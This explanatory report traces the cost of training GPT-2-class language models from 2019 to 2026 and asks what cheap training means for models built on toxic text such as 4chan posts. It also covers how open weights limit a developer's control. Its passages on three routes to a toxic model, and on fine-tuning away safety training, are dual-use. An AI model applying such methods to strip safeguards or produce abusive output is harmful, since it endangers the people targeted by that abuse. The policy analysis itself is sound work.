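# Training small language models from scratch on narrow or toxic text: falling costs and the control of releases

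## How a small language model is trained, modified and released

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. To generate text, one picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and runs the program again. ChatGPT and its competitors are very large language models with additional training in conversation.

Small language models have become cheap to train. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, cost about $43,000 to train. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the price of matching it at about $73, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. At that price, individuals can choose their own training text, a choice once limited to a few companies, which commonly filter out abusive material. Researchers and hobbyists have trained models on posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board notorious for racist abuse,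 and on books from a single historical period. Some of them have published their models for anyone to download.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them, and one token covers roughly four characters of English. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, treated the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

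p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The program calculates these probabilities with a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in it are the model's parameters, or weights. Before training, the parameters are random, and so is the output. During training, the program processes a piece of real text, computes the probability it gave to each token that came next, and shifts every parameter slightly to raise those probabilities. It repeats this over billions of tokens. Nobody labels the text or writes grammar rules. This first, long phase is called pretraining. It produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests.

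Training lowers the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8. A loss of 3 means that the correct token typically got a probability of about 5%. A model can lower its training loss by memorising, so developers also compute the validation loss, which is the loss on text that they kept out of training. Losses per token are hard to compare between models that cut text into different tokens. nanochat, Karpathy's public training code, avoids this problem by measuring the loss per byte. *MoME* (2026), a paper that uses this code, describes how it adds up the loss over a text, converts the sum to bits and divides by the number of bytes.

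A low validation loss shows only that a model predicts text of the kind in the validation set. A model trained on forum posts could do well on forum posts and badly on an encyclopedia. To compare general ability, hobbyists mostly use the CORE score, which *DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced as an average over 22 tasks. They include Jeopardy questions, school science exams, reading comprehension, and guessing the last word of a passage. For each task the score is

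(accuracy − accuracy of random guessing) / (1 − accuracy of random guessing)

so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfection. A model that gets 44% on four-option questions, where guessing gets 25%, scores about 0.25. That is close to the overall CORE score of the largest GPT-2, 0.2565, which is the mark a new model has to beat to count as its equal. None of the 22 tasks tests how abusive or how persuasive a model's prose is. Two models with the same CORE score can write very different things.

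### What GPT-2 is and what it can do

"GPT-2" is a family of models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release, lists four sizes: 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion parameters. (The original paper gave the three smaller ones as 117, 345 and 762 million.) The $43,000 and the CORE score of 0.2565 are for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Reproducing that model is easily confused with reproducing the smallest, which takes much less computation. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28*, Thomas got almost to the level of the 124-million-parameter version in about 48 hours on one gaming graphics card at home. Thomas's model is essentially the same network but has 163 million parameters, because it stores separate tables for reading tokens in and writing them out, while GPT-2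 uses one table of 39 million numbers for both.

OpenAI trained all four sizes on the same 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. It chose pages that Reddit users had linked to, if the link had earned at least three points from other users.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the company's 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote reasonable samples about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones. It repeated itself, changed the subject without reason, and sometimes described fires burning under water. Readers still found its text fairly credible. In a Cornell University survey that OpenAI published with the final release, people rated the largest model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version.

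Radford and colleagues found that the largest GPT-2 model answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. The smallest did no better than the 1.0% scored by always giving the most common answer for that type of question. The largest model's summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. To get a summary at all, the researchers had to put "TL;DR:" after the article, because a base model isn't trained to follow requests. They called GPT-2's performance without task-specific training "far from use-able" in practice.

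The leading models of late 2026 can write working software and answer expert questions from a plain request. A GPT-2-class model can't do either with any reliability. Mintlify's *Welcome to nanochat*, a guide to Karpathy's code, compares the modern equivalent to a "kindergartener", even after training in conversation. People can also run a better model themselves, without going to a leading company. In November 2026 Willison was running Qwen 3.8 on a laptop. It is a downloadable model with 27 billion parameters, eighteen times as many as the largest GPT-2. So someone who wants a capable model has little reason to train a GPT-2-class one. The remaining reasons are curiosity, research, and control over the text the model is trained on. A GPT-2-class model's weaknesses on facts and long arguments may hardly matter to someone who wants a stream of short abusive posts.

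### Counting the work of training

The usual measure of a training run's size is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a rule of thumb for it. Passing one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2N operations for a model with N parameters. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice that, another 4N. For D tokens of training text the total is

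C ≈ 6 × N × D

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 25 billion tokens of text, C ≈ 6 × 10⁹ × 25 × 10⁹ = 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations.

This is close to a real case. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open research model of about this size, on between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens. Each run finished within 12 hours on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is at most 192 chip-hours. Dividing the total operations in a run by the chip time gives around 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. The same formula for total operations gives roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ for the run Thomas did at home, on about 3.3 billion tokens. Mintlify gives 4 × 10¹⁹ for a nanochat run that reaches the level of the largest GPT-2.

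The formula is an approximation. Kaplan and colleagues left the token tables out of N, while *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) discusses later work that counted every parameter. The choice makes little difference for a very large model, but it matters for the smallest GPT-2, where the table accounts for nearly a third of all parameters. Compute alone does not determine a model's quality, because the text and the training method matter too, and each further increase in compute improves the model less. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with enough data, doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by only about 5%. Because C is easy to estimate before a run begins, some laws use it to set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties.

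### Three routes to a toxic model

Someone who wants a model that writes like the users of an extremist forum can train one from scratch, or take an existing model and either continue its pretraining or fine-tune it.

*Pretraining from scratch* begins with random parameters and a corpus that includes the forum. Everything the model can do, including forming a sentence, has to come from that corpus. Li and colleagues used this method with 4chan, keeping the amount of clean web text fixed and adding 4chan posts in steps, up to 25% of the total. They wanted to know whether a model trained on toxic text is easier to steer away from it afterwards.

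*Continued pretraining* resumes a finished model's next-token training on new text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes an experiment that continued GPT-2's training on about 150,000 web documents. One version was trained on non-toxic documents, to try to make its output less toxic, and another on toxic ones for comparison. GPT-2's original training set had about fifty times as many documents, so if the documents are of similar length, one pass over the new set takes about a fiftieth of the compute of one pass over the original.

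*Fine-tuning* also starts from a finished model but uses a smaller body of text, chosen to change what the model does. Companies fine-tune base models to make them follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but the same technique can train a model to comply with harmful requests. Authors draw the line between fine-tuning and continued pretraining in different places, since the underlying arithmetic can be identical.

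The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher made GPT-4chan, the best-known toxic model, by fine-tuning GPT-J on posts from 4chan's politics board (The Gradient, 2022). GPT-J was an existing model that anyone could download, and GPT-4chan's general command of English came from it. Headlines at the time called GPT-4chan an AI trained on 4chan, which is true only of the last step of its training.

The choice of route matters for policy because fine-tuning and continued pretraining require a released base model, while pretraining from scratch does not. Developers could in principle prevent the first two by withholding their base models, but suitable ones have been public since 2019. Rules on releasing models do not affect pretraining from scratch until the maker decides to publish the result. The main barriers to it so far have been cost and effort.

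### Publishing the weights

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers. The largest GPT-2 takes up about 3 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A developer can keep the file private and let people use the model through a website, or publish the file, which makes the model open-weights. People who download the file can run the model on their own computers, fine-tune it and pass it on.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes the control a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut off a customer. After releasing the weights, it does not see how people use the model, and users can remove any safety training by fine-tuning. The developer and the hosting site can stop new downloads, but they cannot delete the copies people already hold, and those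 people can share them directly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes this as having "no undo button", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing misuse a shared international interest partly for this reason. The same properties make open weights useful. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to anyone, and researchers who study hate speech can use a model that has no filter to suppress it.

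Most people who publish weights put them on a model hub, a website that hosts models for download. The largest is probably Hugging Face, whose *Hub documentation* mentions "millions" of models. A hub can take a model down, and it can offer gated access, where users must request access before they download. Hugging Face says that gated collections, by default, approve users automatically once they agree to share their contact details; an owner who wants to examine each request has to switch on manual review. Automatic approval refuses nobody who agrees to this, though the record of who asked may deter some people.

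In a staged release, the developer first publishes a small or restricted version of a model, then watches for misuse before publishing fuller versions. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, releasing the 124-million-parameter version in February 2019 and the 1.5-billion-parameter version that November. This approach depends on nobody else publishing an equivalent model in the meantime.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues propose judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the risk of misuse beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already make possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses much the same definition. By this measure, releasing a model that can do harm may add little risk if people could already do the same harm without it.

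Releasing a GPT-2-class model trained on racist posts adds little to what is already available. The posts already exist, as do GPT-2, GPT-J and much stronger open models that anyone with modest skills can fine-tune on them. A ready-made file still helps people who would not have managed the fine-tuning, and how many such people there are is an empirical question. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the research on seven kinds of misuse in 2024 and found that for most of them past studies did not clearly assess the marginal risk.

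As falling costs make it easier to train a model at home, any single release adds less risk, so marginal risk can fall while total harm rises. OpenAI conceded in 2019 that determined people could replicate a model without a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the related concern that many small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one. Someone who considers only marginal risk would approve each increase without accounting for the total.

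How far has the cost of training a GPT-2-class model fallen, and for what kinds of text? Since fine-tuning was already cheap, what does that fall imply for the release of models trained on harmful material? And can controls on releasing weights still work once the people they are meant to stop can train such models themselves?

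## What it has cost to train a GPT-2-class model, 2019 to 2026

Matching the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $40 by June 2026. The cost of matching the 124-million-parameter version fell from about $20 in May 2024 to about 50 cents two years later. Nearly all of these figures are the length of one training run in hours multiplied by the hourly rent of the machines.

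### The 1.5-billion-parameter version

The $43,000 figure is Karpathy's estimate, based on a 2019 Reddit thread and a Hugging Face page about the model, not on OpenAI's accounts. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, the write-up of the $73 run, he multiplied 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors by 168 hours by $8 an hour, which makes $43,008. The order of magnitude is probably right, since OpenGPT-2's developers estimated that their replication, from the same year, cost about $50,000.

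By July 2024, a single rented server could train a GPT-2-class model in a day. Karpathy did so with llm.c, a compact training program written in C, on a machine with eight H100 chips. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), a digest of Karpathy's post, reports a cost of $672. Karpathy warned that the program still needed tuning and that the evaluation of the finished model was not comprehensive.

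That October, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) reported training a model of the same size for $233. The model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most likely ending for a short description of an everyday scene. Jordan priced Karpathy's earlier run at $576 instead of $672. The difference seems to come from hourly rental rates, since $672 for 24 hours is $28 an hour and $576 is $24. If so, the price of that run fell by a seventh without any increase in training speed.

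Karpathy's next project, nanochat, came out in October 2025. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reported Karpathy's estimate that 12 hours on a $24-an-hour server, or $288, would produce a model slightly better than GPT-2. The "$100 ChatGPT" in the project's publicity was a weaker model that took four hours. The $73 run followed in January 2026, when Karpathy also opened a leaderboard for the shortest time to reach GPT-2's CORE score on eight H100s. The front page of nanochat lists the records down to 2.02 hours, set in early March. nanochat's *Leaderboard* describes each run and adds one of 1.80 hours, whose improvements all came from an AI agent experimenting on a smaller model. At $24 an hour, 1.80 hours cost $43, a thousandth of the 2019 figure. *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (lzwjava, 2026), an AI-written log of a hobbyist's training run, gives the record as 1.65 hours by June.

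| Date | Project | Parameters | Hardware | Hours | Price | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 32 TPU v3 | 168 | $43,008 | CORE 0.2565 (the mark to beat) |
| July 2024 | llm.c | 1.5 billion | 8 H100 | 24 | $672 | HellaSwag |
| October 2024 | modded-nanogpt, scaled up | 1.5 billion | 8 H100 | about 9.7, judging by the price | $233 | HellaSwag |
| October 2025 | nanochat | – | 8 H100 | 12 | $288 | CORE |
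| 29 January 2026 | nanochat | 0.73 billion | 8 H100 | 3.04 | $73 | CORE 0.2585 |
| 5 February 2026 | nanochat | 0.92 billion | 8 H100 | 2.76 | $66 | CORE 0.2602 |
| early March 2026 | nanochat | 0.73 billion | 8 H100 | 2.02 | $48 | CORE 0.2571, average of 7 runs |
| 9 March 2026 | nanochat | 0.73 billion | 8 H100 | 1.80 | $43 | CORE 0.2690, average of 5 runs |
| by June 2026 | nanochat | – | 8 H100 | 1.65 | $40 | CORE |

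The parameter counts for nanochat follow from Karpathy's published settings and leave out the token tables. The January run made 16,704 training steps of 524,288 tokens each, at 12 tokens per parameter, which implies about 730 million parameters. Nanochat therefore gets the same score as the largest GPT-2 with about half as many parameters.

The cost fell from $43,008 to $73, a factor of 589, which Karpathy rounded to 600. Over seven years, it fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year on average, halving roughly every nine months. Karpathy thinks this understates the trend and expects further gains.

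The price fell faster after July 2024. It dropped from $43,008 in early 2019 to $672 in July 2024, about 2.2-fold a year, and then to $73 in January 2026, about fourfold a year. Chips and training methods may have improved faster in the second period, but hobbyists also began competing in public to train a GPT-2-class model cheaply. If someone had tried as hard in 2022, the curve would probably look smoother. The 2.5-fold rate is an average between two endpoints, one of which depends on when people got interested, so it is a poor guide to how much the price will fall in any single year.

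### The 124-million-parameter version

In May 2024 Karpathy used llm.c to train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20. He used eight A100s, the generation of Nvidia chips before the H100, and 10 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web text (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). On eight H100s the same training took 45 minutes.

Jordan turned that 45-minute run into a speedrun, a public contest to train a model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model must reach a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, the same loss as Karpathy's copy. Contestants may change the network and the training method but not the text.

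METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, and the cost from $18 to 57 cents at $24 an hour. Most of the saving came in the first six months, when the record fell to five minutes. It reached three minutes by January 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record then barely moved until July 2025, when a new burst of work took it to 2 minutes 20 seconds.

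Recent gains have been small. In May 2026 djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, described a class project at Yale that cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds. In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported that the company's automated research system had cut the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. The same announcement includes a result called "NanoChat", from a test that aims for the lowest loss after five minutes of training on one chip. The name makes it easy to mistake for a new record in matching the larger GPT-2, but the test doesn't measure the cost of reaching that level.

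| Date | Project | Hardware | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | llm.c | 8 A100 | 90 minutes | $20 |
| May 2024 | llm.c, speedrun baseline | 8 H100 | 45 minutes | $18.00 |
| November 2024 | speedrun | 8 H100 | 5.03 minutes | $2.01 |
| January 2025 | speedrun | 8 H100 | 2.93 minutes | $1.17 |
| about October 2025 | speedrun | 8 H100 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | $0.93 |
| March 2026 | speedrun | 8 H100 | 1.43 minutes | $0.57 |
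| May 2026 | speedrun | 8 H100 | 81.2 seconds | $0.54 |
| June 2026 | speedrun (Recursive) | 8 H100 | 77.5 seconds | $0.52 |

All the models in this table are about the size of the smallest GPT-2 and are measured against a FineWeb loss of about 3.28. The H100 prices are based on a rate of $24 an hour.

People can also train these models on their own computers instead of renting. Thomas's 48-hour run at home would have used about $5 of electricity, if the computer drew half a kilowatt and a kilowatt-hour cost 20 cents. lzwjava was training a 12-layer nanochat model on an RTX 4070, a mid-range gaming card, and expected the run to take a little over a day. Both methods are slower and probably more expensive than the speedrun, but neither requires a cloud account or leaves a record with a cloud company.

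These prices are for a low, fixed target, and they rise quickly for higher ones. In the 2024 post describing his $20 run, Karpathy estimated that training a 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, would cost about $2,000. That version has only about three times as many parameters as the model in the $20 run, but OpenAI trained the GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, thirty times as many as Karpathy had used.

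### Whether the runs really match GPT-2

The 2024 runs in the first table had to match GPT-2 on HellaSwag and the 2026 runs had to match it on CORE, so the $672 model and the $73 model met different standards. The speedrun models only had to predict FineWeb text well, and they had an advantage because, unlike GPT-2, they had trained on FineWeb.

A contest with a single target number also encourages people to improve that number and nothing else. The speedrun "suffers from benchmark hacking", according to *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, though that analysis still treats the contest as a useful small-scale model of progress. Jordan concedes that some of the tricks are unlikely to work on bigger models. Jordan's best evidence that the rest do is the $233 run, which applied the speedrun's October 2024 methods to a network twelve times the size and reached GPT-2's level for 40% of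 the cost of Karpathy's version.

CORE covers much more than one kind of text, but it is noisy. Karpathy repeated the 2.02-hour run seven times with identical settings. The scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, and three fell below GPT-2's 0.2565. The average, 0.2571, was just above it. By these results, a single $48 run had a little better than an even chance of beating GPT-2, and repeating it until one succeeded would cost about $85 on average.

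The January run that produced the $73 figure scored 0.2585. It beat GPT-2 by 0.002, an eighth of the spread Karpathy later found between identical runs, so it may have succeeded by luck. The 1.80-hour version averaged 0.2690 over five runs, comfortably above GPT-2. The claim that the largest GPT-2's CORE score can be matched for under $50 of computing therefore looks sound, though exactly when it became true is less certain.

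The speedrun handles noise better because its rules require enough repeat runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28.

### What the headline prices leave out

Karpathy's timings cover only the training steps. They exclude evaluation, logging, setting up the machine, downloading the text and building the tokenizer. The untimed work is proportionally much larger in the speedrun. According to Jordan's instructions from early 2025, the code takes around five minutes to compile the first time, which the contest doesn't count. Five minutes on eight H100s cost $2, roughly four times the 52 cents for a 77.5-second training run. A newcomer who rents a server to reproduce the latest record can expect to pay a few dollars.

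A much larger omission is the cost of failed attempts. METR points out that the public record of the speedrun contains only successes. The Yale students went through dozens of failed experiments for their 0.6 seconds, on chips that other people provided. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives a rare full count. The company set two AI agents to work for two weeks on a variant of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on idle H200s, a later Nvidia chip, to lower the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. A Korean news report, 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), puts the H200 rent in September 2026 at $4.56 an hour. At that rate, the work would have cost about $64,000, half as much again as OpenAI's original training run.

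People who come later pay for none of this, because the winners publish their code. Their price is close to the headline figure, and it is the relevant one for judging who can afford to train a GPT-2-class model. The 2019 price of $43,000 also leaves out research, since it covers one week-long run and nothing that OpenAI tried beforehand. OpenAI had to do that research, which a hobbyist in 2026 can skip, so the total cost of getting from nothing to a working model must have fallen by more than 589-fold, though I know of no estimate of how much more.

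People who use nanochat also save on preparing text, because it downloads web pages that other organisations have already collected, filtered and shuffled. It first used Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu and switched to Nvidia's ClimbMix in March 2026. Anyone who wants to train on different text has to gather and clean it, then check whether Karpathy's settings still suit it. None of the records includes a price for that work, or for anybody's time. Karpathy does much of the testing on a 12-layer model that trains in about five minutes, so each experiment costs about $2 in rent.

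The nanochat code can also run on a single H100 instead of eight. Training then takes eight times as long but costs about the same, and the results are almost identical.

### The rent of an H100

All the 2026 prices above assume $3 per H100 per hour. In the price history that accompanies *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, the average hourly rent fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025. It then stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 until March 2026.

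Over the last months of that period, H100s became hard to get, even though the average hardly moved. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis also lists on-demand H100s, the kind a hobbyist would rent for an afternoon, as sold out from February to April. Some people with $50 to spend may therefore have been unable to rent a machine in the months when nanochat's records were falling fastest.

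Rental prices fluctuated in the autumn. 정 reported a rise from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September. By mid-October, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported a rate of $2.95 for 28 November. That is about 5% above SemiAnalysis's figure for March, but the two sources measure rents differently, so a gap this small may not reflect a real change in price.

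List prices at the bigger providers are higher. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, a Chinese news item. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives $5.97 for capacity reserved in advance from Amazon and a market range of $1.49 to $6.98.

A 1.65-hour run on eight chips uses 13.2 chip-hours. At late-2026 rates it would cost:

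| Rate | Per H100-hour | Price of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest listed, October | $1.49 | $20 |
| Completed rentals, mid-October | $2.74 | $36 |
| Market rate, 28 November | $2.95 | $39 |
| Median advertised, mid-October | $3.53 | $47 |
| Nebius, from 1 October | $4.50 | $59 |
| Amazon, October | $5.97 | $79 |

Whether the price is "less than $50" therefore depends on the provider. According to nanochat's front page, the 2.02-hour run could also cost about $15 on spot instances, machines that the provider can take back at any time. That works out to 93 cents per chip-hour, well below the lowest rate IntuitionLabs found in October, so that price was probably unavailable by then.

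The choice of provider also affects the long-run trend, but only slightly. At Amazon's rate, the January run would have cost $145 instead of $73, and the cost would have fallen about 300-fold since 2019, or 2.3-fold a year.

Since mid-2025, cheaper H100s have contributed almost nothing to the fall in price. The price fell from $288 to $40 between October 2025 and June 2026 entirely because training time fell from 12 hours to 1.65, at the same assumed rent. Switching to newer chips doesn't necessarily save money. EconoTimes put the H200 at $6.88 an hour in late November and the newer B200 at $9.52, so a B200 has to train a model more than three times as fast as an H100 rented at $3 an hour to save money. If H100 rents doubled from $3, the 1.65-hour run would cost about $79, slightly more than Karpathy paid in January.

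## Where the savings came from, and whether they carry over to toxic text

Karpathy credits the fall in training cost from $43,000 to $73 to improvements in chips, the software that runs on them, training algorithms and training text, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Those shares determine how much of the saving remains for someone who trains on abusive forum posts instead of educational web pages.

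### Splitting the fall into causes

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guessed that cheaper hardware cut costs 6-fold, better learning algorithms 5-fold, code that makes better use of the chips 2.5-fold, and better data 8-fold. Byrnes chose these figures so that they would multiply to the known total of 600-fold. Only the hardware figure has a source, an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that computing per dollar improves by 30% a year. Byrnes admits to having no experience of training language models, so the 8-fold figure for data is a plausible hunch.

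Hans Gundlach's *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* uses actual prices, but only up to July 2024, when Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 for $672, a 74-fold fall from $50,000. In 2019 Google's TPU v3 offered up to 420 trillion operations a second for $8 an hour. In 2024 an H100 offered up to 1,979 trillion for $3.44, making each operation about 11 times cheaper. Karpathy's run also needed only about a third as many operations as OpenAI's. That leaves a factor of about 2.25 for software that uses more of the chip's capacity.

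Gundlach warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four. The hardware figure is probably too high, because an H100 reaches 1,979 trillion operations per second only with 8-bit numbers or a shortcut for matrices with many zeros, and Karpathy's 2024 program used neither. At the standard 16-bit rate, which is about half as high, hardware accounts for a 5.5-fold saving, close to Byrnes's guess, and software accounts for a 4.5-fold saving.

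The speedrun is much better documented because contestants publish the code for every record. In April 2026 METR sorted the speedrun's 77 records by where the idea came from. Ideas imported from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times, which multiply to the 31-fold total, allowing for rounding. Only one of the first 20 records used an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones. METR also graded the records by difficulty, and those graded shallow or moderate account for a 21-fold speedup out of the 31-fold total. One contestant made training 30% faster largely by switching to a newly released library function. The grades are the judgement of one researcher, who had help from an AI assistant. But even allowing for large errors, most of the gain came from ideas that were already public but had not yet been combined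 in a small training program.

METR also cites two estimates of the whole gain since 2019, by Gundlach and by Parker Whitfill. They differ almost tenfold because they count different things:

| Estimate | Factor | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 31 | May 2024 to March 2026 | Training time, same chips and same text |
| Gundlach | about 75 | 2019 to July 2024 | Price, including cheaper chips |
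| Whitfill | 707 | 2019 to 2026 | Training time, same chips |
| Karpathy | 589 | 2019 to January 2026 | Price, including cheaper chips and better text |

Gundlach's 75 appears to be the ratio of $50,000 to $672, so it covers savings only up to about the start of the speedrun. Gundlach's other figures are gains of about 30-fold from the speedrun, roughly 10-fold from better text and better use of it, judging by the smallest GPT-2, and 2.25-fold from software. Their product is 675, close to Whitfill's total, though with factors this rough the match is partly luck.

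Whitfill and Gundlach agree that compute efficiency, the gain from needing fewer operations to reach the same quality, has grown by 1.6 to 1.7-fold a year. The price fell faster, by about 2.5-fold a year, because chips also got cheaper and text got better. The efficiency rate is an average, and progress has been very uneven. Gundlach's rate of 1.61-fold a year compounds to 28-fold over seven years, while the speedrun gained 31-fold in under two years.

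Small models have gained less from new algorithms than large ones. A widely cited estimate put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations one by one, surveyed the literature for the rest, and could account for less than 100-fold at small scale. Much of the difference comes from changes that help more as models grow. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise found a gain of about 3.5-fold on a small model from three improvements that work at any size, and estimated 10 to 50-fold or more from scale-dependent ones. Hobbyists have therefore missed most of the gains that the leading companies made.

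### Three savings, step by step

The Muon optimizer was the speedrun's main invention. An optimizer decides how far to move each parameter after the model has processed a batch of text. The parameters sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, and mathematicians can break any proposed change to a matrix into independent directions, each with its own size. Usually a few directions are far larger than the rest, so the model learns quickly along those and slowly along the others. Muon makes the sizes roughly equal. Finding the directions exactly would take too long, so it scales the matrix down and then puts every size x several times through the polynomial

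3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A chip can do this to the whole matrix with ordinary multiplications, without working out what the directions are. Sizes of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.68 and 0.71 after five rounds. The coefficients used in this calculation are in the training code that Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reproduces. Muon cut the speedrun record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, according to Trendshift's copy of the contest's record list. METR notes that the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted Muon.

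Eight-bit arithmetic makes training faster but less precise. nanochat normally uses 16 bits for each number in its matrix multiplications. An H100 can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, but 8 bits allow only 256 different values. The software rescales each matrix first so that its numbers fit the narrow range. Each training step then takes less time but teaches the model slightly less. According to the nanochat leaderboard, training time fell from 3.04 hours to 2.91, or 4.3%, when Karpathy made this switch in February 2026. He also changed to a slightly larger network trained on less text, so the 4.3% doesn't isolate the effect of 8-bit arithmetic. People whose graphics cards lack 8-bit hardware can leave the option off.

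Better text saved far more. Switching in March from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, to ClimbMix cut the training time by 27%. Karpathy had already tried three other well-regarded collections, and none had helped, before a contributor called ddudek found that ClimbMix did. Apparently even experts can't reliably tell which text will work before they train on it.

It is harder to tell how much of the fall in cost since 2019 came from the training text. Gundlach accepts Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 on 100 billion tokens, while Karpathy matched it on HellaSwag with fewer than 30 billion from FineWeb-Edu. But OpenAI had only about 10 billion tokens of text and went through them repeatedly, perhaps ten times, so some of the improvement came from using fresh text instead of repeated text. Gundlach estimates the effect of text quality alone at 2- to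 4-fold, well below Byrnes's estimate of 8-fold. FineWeb-Edu may also happen to resemble the material in HellaSwag's questions.

### Skill as a cost

In July 2026 METR estimated that the speedrun had taken about 1,650 hours of labour, worth $250,000 at $150 an hour. It based this on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's reading of every submission. Early records cost only about $200 of labour for each 1% of improvement, because contestants were copying known techniques. Since January 2025 each 1% has taken about 16 hours, or $2,500. Changes that contestants invented took about eight times as much effort per 1% as those they imported. The two contestants interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR calls the labour figures highly uncertain and thinks they are probably too low, since they leave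 out the research that contestants borrowed from.

Someone who downloads the finished code skips this work, but still has to learn enough to run it and to notice when a run has gone wrong. One of METR's interviewees spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning the code and the contest's procedures. At METR's wage, that time is worth $10,500, over 200 times the cost of renting hardware for a GPT-2-class run. Running a published script unchanged takes much less time, perhaps an afternoon, though swapping in different text adds to that.

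### What AI agents can do

AI agents, language models that write and run code by themselves, are taking over part of this work, but in 2025 they were still poor at it. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether agents could reproduce a record when given the code for the previous one, and they struggled even with detailed hints. Karpathy wrote nanochat almost entirely by hand that autumn because coding agents got in the way.

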